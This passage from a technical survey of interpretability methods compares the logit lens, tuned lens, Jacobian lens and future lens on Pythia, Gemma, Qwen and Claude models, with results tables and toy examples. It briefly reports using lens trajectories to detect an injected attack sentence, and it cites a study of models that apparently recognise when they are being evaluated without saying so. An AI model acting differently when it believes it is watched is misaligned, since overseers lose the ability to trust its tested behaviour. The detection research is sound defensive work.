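| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
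| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The tuned lens and the distance baseline both detect the attack perfectly on five tasks. Across all nine tasks, the baseline ties the tuned lens on six, beats it on two and loses only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens does almost as well as the tuned lens. The experiment shows that an attack detectably changes the trajectory, but these results give little reason to build a detector from a tuned lens. The experiment also tested only one attack sentence on one model.

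The result on prediction depth is stronger. The prediction depth of an input is the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared it with the point in training at which the model's top answer to the same question stopped changing, using 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B. Harder questions should both take longer to learn and settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks with published results, from 0.16 on RTE to 0.66 on PiQA. It was higher than with the logit lens on eight of the eleven. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

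This is good evidence that the trajectory measures a real property of the model, because the lens was fitted only to the finished model, with a loss that does not include the order in which the model learned its examples.

Prediction depth is a much weaker indicator of whether an answer is correct. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) applied tuned lenses to five models on multiple-choice questions from eleven datasets. The probability of the model's eventual answer jumped at nearly the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle later, and 97 percent of the correlations between error and depth were positive. But 80 percent of the correlations were below 0.3, too weak to identify individual mistakes from their trajectories. The gap may widen on tasks a model is good at, but the trend was statistically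 significant in only two of the five models.

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to study how models respond to misleading examples. A few-shot prompt shows the model solved examples before the actual question, and Danny Halawi and colleagues had found with the logit lens that wrong examples harm the predictions of earlier layers less than they harm the final output. Their method did not work on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, whose early layers the logit lens cannot read. Tuned lenses showed the same pattern in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On SICK, a test of how two sentences relate in meaning, calibrated accuracy under wrong examples peaked at 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The lens was therefore more accurate at that early layer than the final output it was trained to imitate.

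### Reading an answer before the model has computed it

The main objection to the tuned lens is that every layer's translator is trained to match the model's final output. A translator can therefore achieve a low loss whether its layer has already computed the final answer or only holds information that predicts it.

Suppose we prompt a model for the capital of France. Hidden states again have two entries and there is no normalization, but the two vocabulary tokens are now France, with direction (1, 0), and Paris, with direction (0, 1). At the middle layer, the hidden state is (2, 0), which represents France as the country in the prompt. Later layers retrieve the capital and add (−2, 3), so the final hidden state is (0, 3) and the model answers Paris with a probability of 95 percent.

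The logit lens at the middle layer gives France 88 percent. That is the correct account of what the layer holds, but as a prediction of the output it costs 2.7 bits of KL divergence. Training can remove the whole cost with the translator

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which reads Paris with 95 percent at a layer where the model has not yet looked up the capital. The translator has done the lookup itself.

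In the earlier Paris and Rome example, the tuned lens correctly read Paris from the middle layer, which held the word in different coordinates. Here the same reading is wrong about what the layer contains. In both cases the tuned lens gives Paris and the logit lens gives something else, so a researcher cannot tell from these readings alone which case applies.

The causal tests also cannot rule out that the lens skips ahead of the model's own computation. In the France example, the lens and the model both depend on the France direction, which the model's later layers use to look up the capital. Erasing that direction weakens Paris in both outputs, so a lens that skips ahead can still pass with high influence correlation and high alignment. The tests establish that the lens starts from the features the model uses, but not how much of the remaining computation the translator performs itself.

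Belrose and colleagues point out that their loss does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used decoders without this protection. It trained small neural networks to predict the correct answers from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, Google's two-billion-parameter model. On geography questions, the best decoder was right every time, while the model was right 60 percent of the time. On sequences such as the days of the week, a decoder found the next item more than half the time at layer 1. Billa attributes such early readings to a nonlinear encoding of the answer in the model. A simpler possibility is that the decoder learned the order of the sequence during its own training.

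The KL loss prevents this, but it does not stop a translator at layer 10 from anticipating what layers 11 to 30 will do, because those layers are also part of the model. The broader problem is older than lenses: according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in hidden states, and researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding it there.

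A translator can skip further ahead when the later computation is more regular, because a single affine map can anticipate a step only if that step usually has the same result. The experiment with wrong examples fits this limit. Prompts full of false answers are rare in ordinary training text, so a translator has little opportunity to learn what the late layers do with them, and the middle layers' better answer stays visible. The risk that a translator skips ahead is greatest for routine conversions, such as from a country to its capital or from a word to its translation.

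The choice of lens matters most in translation. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens to study which language multilingual models work in internally. Suppose such a model passes through the English word "flower" before it outputs the French "fleur". A tuned lens has a lower loss if it turns the vector for "flower" into "fleur", which removes the English step from the reading. The logit lens avoids this problem because it isn't trained.

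Belrose and colleagues' paper also contains evidence of how much a translator can contribute on its own. Many of a model's weight matrices have rows or columns as long as a hidden state, so a lens can decode them into words. The researchers decoded the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how similar the resulting words were to one another in meaning, then repeated this with randomly shuffled matrices as a control. The shuffled matrices scored about 0.07 under the logit lens and between 0.12 and 0.15 under the tuned lens, at least as high as the real matrices scored under the logit lens. Relative to the shuffled control, the tuned lens brought out more structure than the logit lens for five of the eight kinds of weights. Translators are not trained on weights, so these figures do not transfer to ordinary readings, but they show that a coherent list of words is weak evidence unless the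 same lens gives an incoherent list for random input.

### Where the logit lens did better

Two sets of experiments in 2026 compared the lenses on uses other than predicting the output. Billa's tested them on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states. To make Gemma-2-2B answer "Spanish", for instance, he averaged the hidden states of prompts whose answer is "Spanish", subtracted the average for other prompts, and added the difference to the hidden states of those other prompts at one layer. The effect depends heavily on which layer is used. Billa found the best of the 26 layers for each family of tasks by trying them all, then tested whether each lens could have been used to find it. For each lens, he selected the layer at which it most often decoded the correct answer.

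| Task family | Target prompts | Best layer | Logit lens: layer, share of best effect | Tuned lens: layer, share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 23 | 23, 100% | 25, −2% |
| Geography | 56 | 22 | 25, 0.1% | 22, 100% |
| Sequences | 10 | 24 | 24, 100% | 21, 47% |
| Word changes | 4 | 23 | 24, 99.7% | 22, 88% |
| Analogies | 3 | 24 | 24, 100% | 21, 8% |

The logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four of the five families, while the tuned lens did so in only one. Billa's explanation is that the added vector passes through the model's own normalization and unembedding, without any learned correction. The logit lens measures whether a concept is already in the coordinates that those final steps use. A tuned lens also detects concepts that are not yet in those coordinates, and in three families it pointed to a layer that was too early. In arithmetic, it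 pointed to a layer that was too late, which this explanation does not cover.

The score of four to one overstates the evidence. In three families, the steering vector was computed from ten or fewer target prompts, and Billa lists fewer than ten as a possible cause of weak steering. The other two families, which had more prompts, split evenly between the two lenses. Another of his results supports the general point better. An ordinary classifier could identify the concept at every layer with more than 93 percent accuracy, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. Information that a trained decoder can extract is often not in a form that affects the model's output.

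The other comparison used vision-language models, which turn each patch of an image into a vector and feed these vectors to a language model as if they were tokens. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) decoded the hidden states at the patch positions and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five words related to the patch. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84 percent of cases. The researchers trained tuned lenses for four combinations of language model and image encoder.

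| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Change from tuning, in points | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | +1.8 | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | −0.8 | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | −3.4 | 74.3% |
| OLMo 7B, CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | −9.1 | 72.3% |

The percentages are the share of patches with a meaningful reading, averaged over layers. Tuning raised the share by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three. With OLMo, it raised the share in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. LatentLens, the researchers' own method, compares a hidden state with stored hidden states from about three million image captions and returns the closest matches, instead of predicting the output.

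The training target probably explains much of the tuned lens's failure here. These models learned to caption images with a loss that covered only the caption's words, so nothing trained them to output a sensible word at an image position. A lens that imitates their output there is therefore imitating predictions with no particular connection to the patch. The logit lens has a related weakness because it also leans towards the next token. At a position where the image showed the written word "couch", Krojer and colleagues got "couch" from LatentLens and "potato", a plausible continuation, from the logit lens. Their tuned lenses also trained on only about 1.15 million tokens, less than a fiftieth of what Belrose and colleagues used, which may account for some of the shortfall.

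### Late settling in instruction-tuned models

A tuned lens is better suited to comparing two versions of a model, because that comparison is about the output. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) decoded every layer of six pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions, and measured the KL divergence of each layer's prediction from the same model's final prediction. In all six pairs, the instruction-tuned version's predictions stayed further from its final one until later layers.

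A model that ends with a very confident prediction has to change its prediction more to get there, which could produce such a gap by itself. Zhou therefore matched the positions he compared by the confidence and entropy of the final prediction. The gap in the late layers remained with both lenses, but it was nearly twice as large with the tuned lens (0.76 nats) as with the logit lens (0.43 nats). (A nat is 1.44 bits.) Zhou cautions that tuned-lens curves are only estimates and lists dependence on the decoder among the study's main limitations. He also measured how much the prediction changes from one layer to the next, without comparing it with the final prediction. The instruction-tuned versions again changed more in late layers. Both checks still decode each layer, so their results still depend on a lens.

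The chat format accounts for about half of the effect. When Zhou ran the same text, written by the instruction-tuned models, through both sets of models, the instruction-tuned versions exceeded the pretrained ones by 1.18 nats with the usual chat markers and by 0.55 nats without them. On text written by the pretrained models, and after matching for confidence, the gap was 0.03 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero. The matching was less exact in that test.

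Zhou also replaced the MLPs in roughly the last 40 percent of layers of each pretrained model with those of its instruction-tuned version, which raised the late KL divergence by 0.34 nats. The reverse replacement lowered it by 0.51 nats, while random changes of matched size had almost no effect. In a follow-up experiment, the replacement in pretrained models had an effect of only 0.07 nats, with an interval that included zero, but the reverse replacement still lowered the divergence. Late settling in instruction-tuned models is therefore well supported on chat-style text, and late MLPs contribute to it, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

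### When to use a tuned lens

A tuned-lens reading of "Paris" at layer 20 means that one affine map can predict, from that layer's hidden state, that the model will answer "Paris". The tuned lens is the better choice for questions about what can be predicted from a hidden state, such as how early an output becomes predictable, how this differs between inputs or between versions of a model, and which inputs take unusually long to settle. The results on training order show that it measures such things more reliably than the logit lens. Billa similarly recommends the tuned lens for finding out when a concept first emerges, but the logit lens for choosing a steering layer.

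The tuned lens also works on models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens fails, and it can correct faulty readings on newer ones. At layer 27, the last layer of a small Qwen model, the logit lens as Billa applied it decoded almost no geography answers correctly, while the tuned lens decoded 58 percent. On Gemma, a similar drop in accuracy at the final layer persisted even with the tuned lens.

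For intermediate steps, such as a country on the way to its capital, the logit lens is safer in the layers where its output is readable. If the tuned lens shows the final answer several layers earlier, a patching experiment can help determine whether the hidden state already holds that answer or the translator predicts it before the model computes it. The experiment copies the hidden state into a late layer of a run on an unrelated prompt, leaving few layers to do a lookup. If the model then outputs "Paris", the hidden state probably held the word in usable form. If it outputs "France", the translator predicted the answer before the model had computed it. If it outputs neither, the result is harder to interpret, because late layers may not be able to use a vector from a much earlier layer. The Jacobian lens addresses the same difficulty with a map derived from the model's own later layers,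 without training to match the final answer.

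## The Jacobian lens: averaged derivatives in place of a trained map

The Jacobian lens takes its map from the derivatives of the model's later layers. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

### From one derivative to an average

Suppose we add a vector to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. This changes the final hidden state at the same position and, through attention, the final hidden states at later positions. If the added vector is small enough, its effect at a position $t'$ is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final hidden state at $t'$ changes with entry $j$ of $h_{\ell,t}$.

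Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over the source positions $t$, over all target positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and over 1,000 prompts from text that resembles pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one square matrix per layer. The lens multiplies the hidden state by it and then applies the model's own normalization and unembedding:

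$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The Jacobian lens uses the tuned lens formula with $J_\ell$ in place of the trained matrix $A_\ell$ and without the constant vector $b_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The lens also assigns each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. If $u_w$ is the unembedding column for token $w$, the token's lens vector is $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$. Apart from the normalization, the token's score is the dot product of $v_w$ with the hidden state. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), $v_w$ is also the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to detect a concept and to add or remove it.

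### Why one prompt is not enough

In the France example, the middle layer holds (2, 0). Suppose that on a prompt asking for the capital, the derivative of the later layers sends (1, 0) to (0, 1.5). Before averaging, the Jacobian for this prompt does the lookup just as the translator did: it turns (2, 0) into (0, 3), which gives Paris a probability of 95 percent.

Suppose that only one context in ten asks for the capital, and in the other nine the later layers pass the France direction on unchanged. The averaged matrix turns (2, 0) into 0.9 × (2, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 3), which is (1.8, 0.3). That gives France 82 percent, which correctly reflects what the layer holds. The result depends on a varied corpus, because an average over only questions about capitals would skip the lookup too.

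Gurnee and colleagues make the same point in general terms, arguing that a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's overall tendency to say a concept with its use of that concept in the current context. Golden (2025) shows in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* how much of the context a single Jacobian can contain. With some changes to the gradient computation, a Jacobian for one input reproduces the model's prediction on that input almost exactly, in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the averaged matrix loses this accuracy.

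In practice, the average needs few prompts. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten prompts were enough to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts, and adding more brought modest gains. Even one 128-token prompt contributes 8,256 pairs of source and target positions. The prompts used for the average are normally unrelated to the text under inspection, and a prompt must not be read with a Jacobian computed from that same prompt.

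The average includes later positions because models often retrieve facts before using them. In his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that already looks up "basketball" and "Chicago" at the second word of "Michael Jordan", although neither is a likely next word. Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions, since variants restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. Unlike the future lens, which decodes a specific later token, the average does not distinguish between later positions.

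Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the final hidden state. Qwen 3.6 27B has a width of 5,120, so Nanda's 25 prompts require 128,000 passes, which software can run in batches. The full corpus of 1,000 prompts contains about 1/500 as much text as Belrose and colleagues used to train a tuned lens. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop the differentiation one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

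### A fitted map and a derivative on the same data

A small example shows how a trained map can differ from a derivative. Let a hidden state contain two features, $a$ and $c$, which are equal in every text of the training data. The later layers use only $a$ and output $2a$. A linear map with weights $w_a$ and $w_c$ fits the data perfectly whenever $w_a + w_c = 2$. The least-norm fit, the solution with the smallest weights, sets both to 1. The derivative of the output is 2 with respect to $a$ and 0 with respect to $c$.

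The two maps agree on all the data. For example, both give 2 when $a = c = 1$. But if a researcher sets $c$ to 0 and leaves $a$ at 1, the fitted map gives 1, while the model still outputs 2, as the derivative predicts. If the researcher instead sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $c$ at 1, the fitted map again gives 1, but the model outputs 0. Finding this difference requires an intervention, because $a$ and $c$ are always equal in ordinary text and accuracy there is the same for both maps.

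Nanda similarly explains why the Jacobian lens shows intermediate steps better than the tuned lens. A regression estimates what the final layer will hold, given that the model is processing "basketball", so it picks up associations that the later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of an infinitesimal push towards "basketball", which is too small to set off that computation. His description fits the regression maps of Yom Din and colleagues more closely than the KL-trained tuned lens, but both learn from correlations. The argument applies only to computation that the push would have to switch on. If a lookup is already running, as in a prompt that asks for a capital, the derivative passes through it, and only the averaging dilutes the result.

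### Intermediate steps under three lenses

Gurnee and colleagues first compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and tuned lens by eye, on six prompts chosen to show how the other two fail. On the question that requires identifying "Mars" before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. On a protein sequence, the Jacobian lens gave a coherent series of intermediate concepts, while the logit lens gave mostly noise and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence.

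The systematic comparison used six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a single-token concept that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. The researchers applied each lens at one position chosen in advance and counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it ranked among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of $k$ into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

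The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that shows the next token reveals nothing useful. Nanda points out that counting a success at any layer probably understates the benefit of the Jacobian lens in the middle of the network, because an intermediate concept may persist into late layers where the logit lens also works.

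The order was almost reversed for predicting the model's output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want the lens to show what precedes the answer. The usual measure of a lens's quality therefore can't show whether a Jacobian lens works, so anyone who builds one needs to check it on prompts with known intermediate steps.

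The comparison also showed a weakness of the tuned lens in early layers. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When the researchers removed the constant vector $b_\ell$, the two lenses gave almost the same readings. The tuned lens's better predictions at these depths therefore come from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text, so a sensible-looking reading there carries little information about the prompt.

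### Does the model use what the lens shows?

The lens's list of words cannot show whether the model uses a concept to reach its answer, so Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts inside the model. Their prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To replace it with "ant", they measure how much of the hidden state lies along each of the two lens vectors, exchange the two amounts at every position, and leave everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model's top answer then changes from 8 to 6.

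On 50 two-hop prompts of this kind, the swap put the answer for the new concept first 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Vectors from the logit lens and the tuned lens flipped the answer less often on all three models. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changes the answer directly because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", since both swaps should then work at the same depth.

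A second control built concept representations without using the lens. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they held the lens part fixed while swapping the remainder, the success rate fell to 6 percent. This is the best evidence that the lens finds something the model specifically uses, rather than just one of many directions correlated with the concept.

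To test the importance of lens vectors on a wider range of tasks, the researchers removed the ten most active ones at every position in a band of layers, except those for tokens among the ten most likely outputs. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped from near-perfect to near zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage were almost unaffected. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, which fits the idea that the deleted vectors carry reasoning steps that the model hasn't written out.

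Gurnee and colleagues interpret this set of representations as resembling a global workspace, a shared store that, in one neuroscientific theory, explains which information is available for report and reasoning. Anthropic adds in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that the results do not settle whether the model is conscious.

A concept can also appear in the lens without affecting the model's output. For eight passages in various languages, the lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but when it had to continue the passage, it still did so in fluent Spanish. Only the swap, not the lens reading, showed which tasks depended on the concept.

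### What the lens cannot read

Jacobian-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or hold such content in a form that the averaged matrix fails to convert. The lens may be weakest here, because it has to summarize the largest number of later layers in one matrix.

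The averaged Jacobian is a linear approximation of a nonlinear network, and it can fail even for a concept the model uses heavily. Suppose a unit in a later layer responds only when a rare concept is strongly present. On ordinary text the unit is off and a small change in the hidden state does not turn it on, so its derivative is zero. The average will then miss an effect that is large whenever the concept occurs. Researchers are still studying how well averaged derivatives capture a model's representations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines this question using the singular values of Jacobians in four open models.

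The lens can name only concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the reader has to connect them. Some concepts may spread over many tokens and never reach the top of the list. The readings also don't show how the model relates the words in a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary restriction explains some of their failed swaps. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, the standard swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Number words did poorly, possibly because the model's representations of small numbers do not align with the vectors for the number tokens.

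Nanda and two co-workers found a case where a different vocabulary helped. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tokens appeared when the lens read ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and lines of verse. Pushing the hidden states away from them made the model less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the result preliminary, because this kind of steering can also damage the model more generally. If the result holds up, a model with an English vocabulary may represent the same thing in a way that no single-token lens can show.

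Information can also guide the output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is not using the corresponding information.

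### Replications on open models

The original experiments used Anthropic's own models, which outside researchers cannot inspect. Nanda's group had an advance draft and repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with new prompts. The multilingual and typo results replicated, and Nanda also counts associations as a success, although the scores were low. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he thinks may be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model.

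The two-hop result is the most troubling of these because it concerns the central claim. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may differ by little more than a general "capital of" direction. For such pairs, swapping the countries partly swaps the capitals too. He still accepts the main findings and expects the lens to help generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, though with many false positives.

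A smaller check supports the claim that the lens works at earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tested a version of the spider prompt on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. With the logit lens, "spider" became visible after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before the readings shifted to "legs" and "claws". The test used only one prompt, and the author already knew which word to look for.

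The lens did badly on GPT-2 in the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. A version built from 30 sequences lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and rebuilding it from 150 sequences hardly changed the outcome. The correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first of these layers and 405th at the ninth, and reached single digits only at the last. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens predicted the output poorly on Sonnet 4.5, so that part does not contradict their results. But the lens also lost on a task where, by the post's reading of the theory, it should have won. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models in the successful tests, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the representations they found depend on model size. The post also discusses another user's suspicion that the lens partly reflects how common a token is, regardless of the prompt.

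*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains standard Jacobian lenses for Qwen and Gemma models and a variant that changes the rules of the backward pass. For models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, anyone building a lens also has to decide how to handle the routing when computing the derivative.

When the lens gives ten words at each of dozens of layers, a reader who knows the expected answer can easily find one that seems to fit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to test whether the lens predicts a model's behaviour. It scores groups of tokens by their total probability and averages over layers 24 to 58 of 63. This range follows from the earlier results on Sonnet 4.5, so it does not depend on the behaviour being predicted.

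## Future lens: reading later tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the hidden state at one position already holds enough information to predict the tokens two or more places ahead. Unlike the Jacobian lens, the future lens decodes each later token separately.

Future Lens uses the running example "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". A transformer outputs one token per pass, so the hidden states at "in" have to produce "New". The model computes "York" at the position of "New", and "City" at the position of "York". The states at "in" therefore don't need to encode "York" as well.

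### Four decoders

The simplest decoder is a linear map from the hidden state to one logit per vocabulary token. Each combination of layer and distance has its own map. To predict "York", the map takes the state at "in" and is trained to reproduce the distribution the model outputs one position later. The experiments used GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, so each map has about 206 million weights.

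A smaller linear map predicts a hidden state and leaves the decoding to the model's own unembedding:

$$\hat h^{L}_{T+N} = f(h^{\ell}_{T})$$

Here $T$ is the position of "in", $L$ is the last layer, and $N$ counts the tokens beyond the next one, so $N=0$ is "New", $N=1$ is "York" and $N=2$ is "City". The map is the same kind that Yom Din and colleagues fitted between layers, except that its target is at a later position. It has about 17 million weights.

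Both maps must get from the state at "in" to "York" in a single linear step. Pal and colleagues therefore also used patching, which makes the model itself the decoder. They ran the model on a generic prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the state from "in" at the same layer. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The prompt is unrelated to New York, so if the model outputs "New York City", the patched state is the likely source. Patchscopes later generalized this procedure.

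A generic prompt may fail because of its wording, even if the hidden state holds the later tokens. The last decoder replaces it with a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors used in place of token embeddings. Training can give these vectors any values, including ones that match no real token. Pal and colleagues trained a soft prompt of ten vectors for each layer and patched the hidden state in at the tenth. They kept the model frozen and trained the vectors to minimize the KL divergence between the patched run's prediction of "York" and the original run's. Prompts trained for this distance also worked well at the others, but prompts trained for more distant tokens did poorly on "York".

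### What the decoders recovered

The researchers trained the linear maps on 100,000 positions from the Pile and the soft prompts on 10,000 of those positions. They tested on another 1,000 positions, which had 535 tokens of preceding text on average. The table gives the best results *Future Lens* reports for each decoder. Each cell gives precision@1, measured against the token the model itself produced at that distance, followed by surprisal.

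| Decoder | Next token ("New") | Second ("York") | Third ("City") | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 97.0% / 0.6 | 48.4% / 4.5 | 43.7% / 4.4 | 46.9% / 3.9 |
| Generic prompt | 97.0% / 0.6 | 20.8% / 8.8 | 30.0% / 6.5 | 36.5% / 5.7 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0% / 0.8 | 29.2% / 14.1 | 19.0% / 13.2 | 15.8% / 13.1 |
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7% / 0.9 | 27.5% / 15.3 | 19.4% / 14.4 | 14.7% / 14.2 |

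The soft prompt recovered the second token in just over 48 percent of cases. A bigram model, which predicts a token from how often pairs of tokens occur together, got 20.1 percent. Second-token accuracy peaked at layer 14, in the middle of the network, while next-token accuracy peaked at the last layer.

Accuracy also depended strongly on the model's confidence. For the second token, the soft prompt was right 26 percent of the time when confidence was below 30 percent, and 95 percent of the time when it was above 90 percent. In the two confidence ranges in between, accuracy was 57 and 77 percent. Pal and colleagues suggest that users can generally trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident.

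The researchers found little sign that such readings work mainly inside long names, where the first token nearly fixes the rest. On named entities of several tokens, accuracy was 44, 42 and 37 percent for the second, third and fourth tokens. The first two figures are close to the overall ones, and the last is ten points lower.

Pal and colleagues used the soft prompts to build a visualization that shows the four tokens decoded from the hidden state at every layer and position. On the text "Marty McFly from", the states at "from" first decode to places such as Australia and Boston. The word "movie" appears from about layer 6 on, and later layers give "Back to the Future". On the project page, they write that by this point the model "already knows that it wants to say" the title. This is a much stronger claim than saying that a decoder can recover the title from the state.

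### What the patched run receives

The formula for the patched runs contains a detail that changes how the table reads. To decode a later token, Pal and colleagues run the model on

$$\big[c_1,\dots,c_M,\;x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}\big] \quad\text{with}\quad h^\ell_M := h^\ell_T$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_M$ is the generic or soft prompt and $x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+N}$ are the tokens that follow "in" in the original run. When the run has to produce "York", its input already includes "New". When it has to produce "City", its input includes "New York". A language model can complete "New York" with "City" whatever state anyone patches in before it.

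The generic prompt's accuracy rises with distance, from 20.8 to 36.5 percent. This suggests that the run relies increasingly on the original tokens in its input, since a single hidden state should hold less about more distant tokens. The linear maps receive only the hidden state, and their accuracy falls with distance, from 29.2 to 15.8 percent for the better one. The table therefore compares methods that receive different inputs. Pal and colleagues suggest that linear decoders cannot easily extract the information needed to complete long words, while the model's own parameters can. But part of the soft prompt's advantage must come from the extra tokens in its input.

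The bigram baseline is the closest control for this. Pal and colleagues say only that they collected it from 900,000 documents of the Pile. If it predicts "York" from "New", as a bigram model normally would, it receives the same extra token as the patched run but no hidden state. The generic prompt beats it by less than one point on the second token, so its result is almost no evidence that the state holds "York". The soft prompt beats it by 28 points, which is hard to explain without a contribution from the state. The matching baselines for the third and fourth tokens would predict from the last two and three tokens, but the paper includes an n-gram baseline only for the second token. A better control at every distance would keep the soft prompt and the original tokens but use no patch, or patch in a state from an unrelated text.

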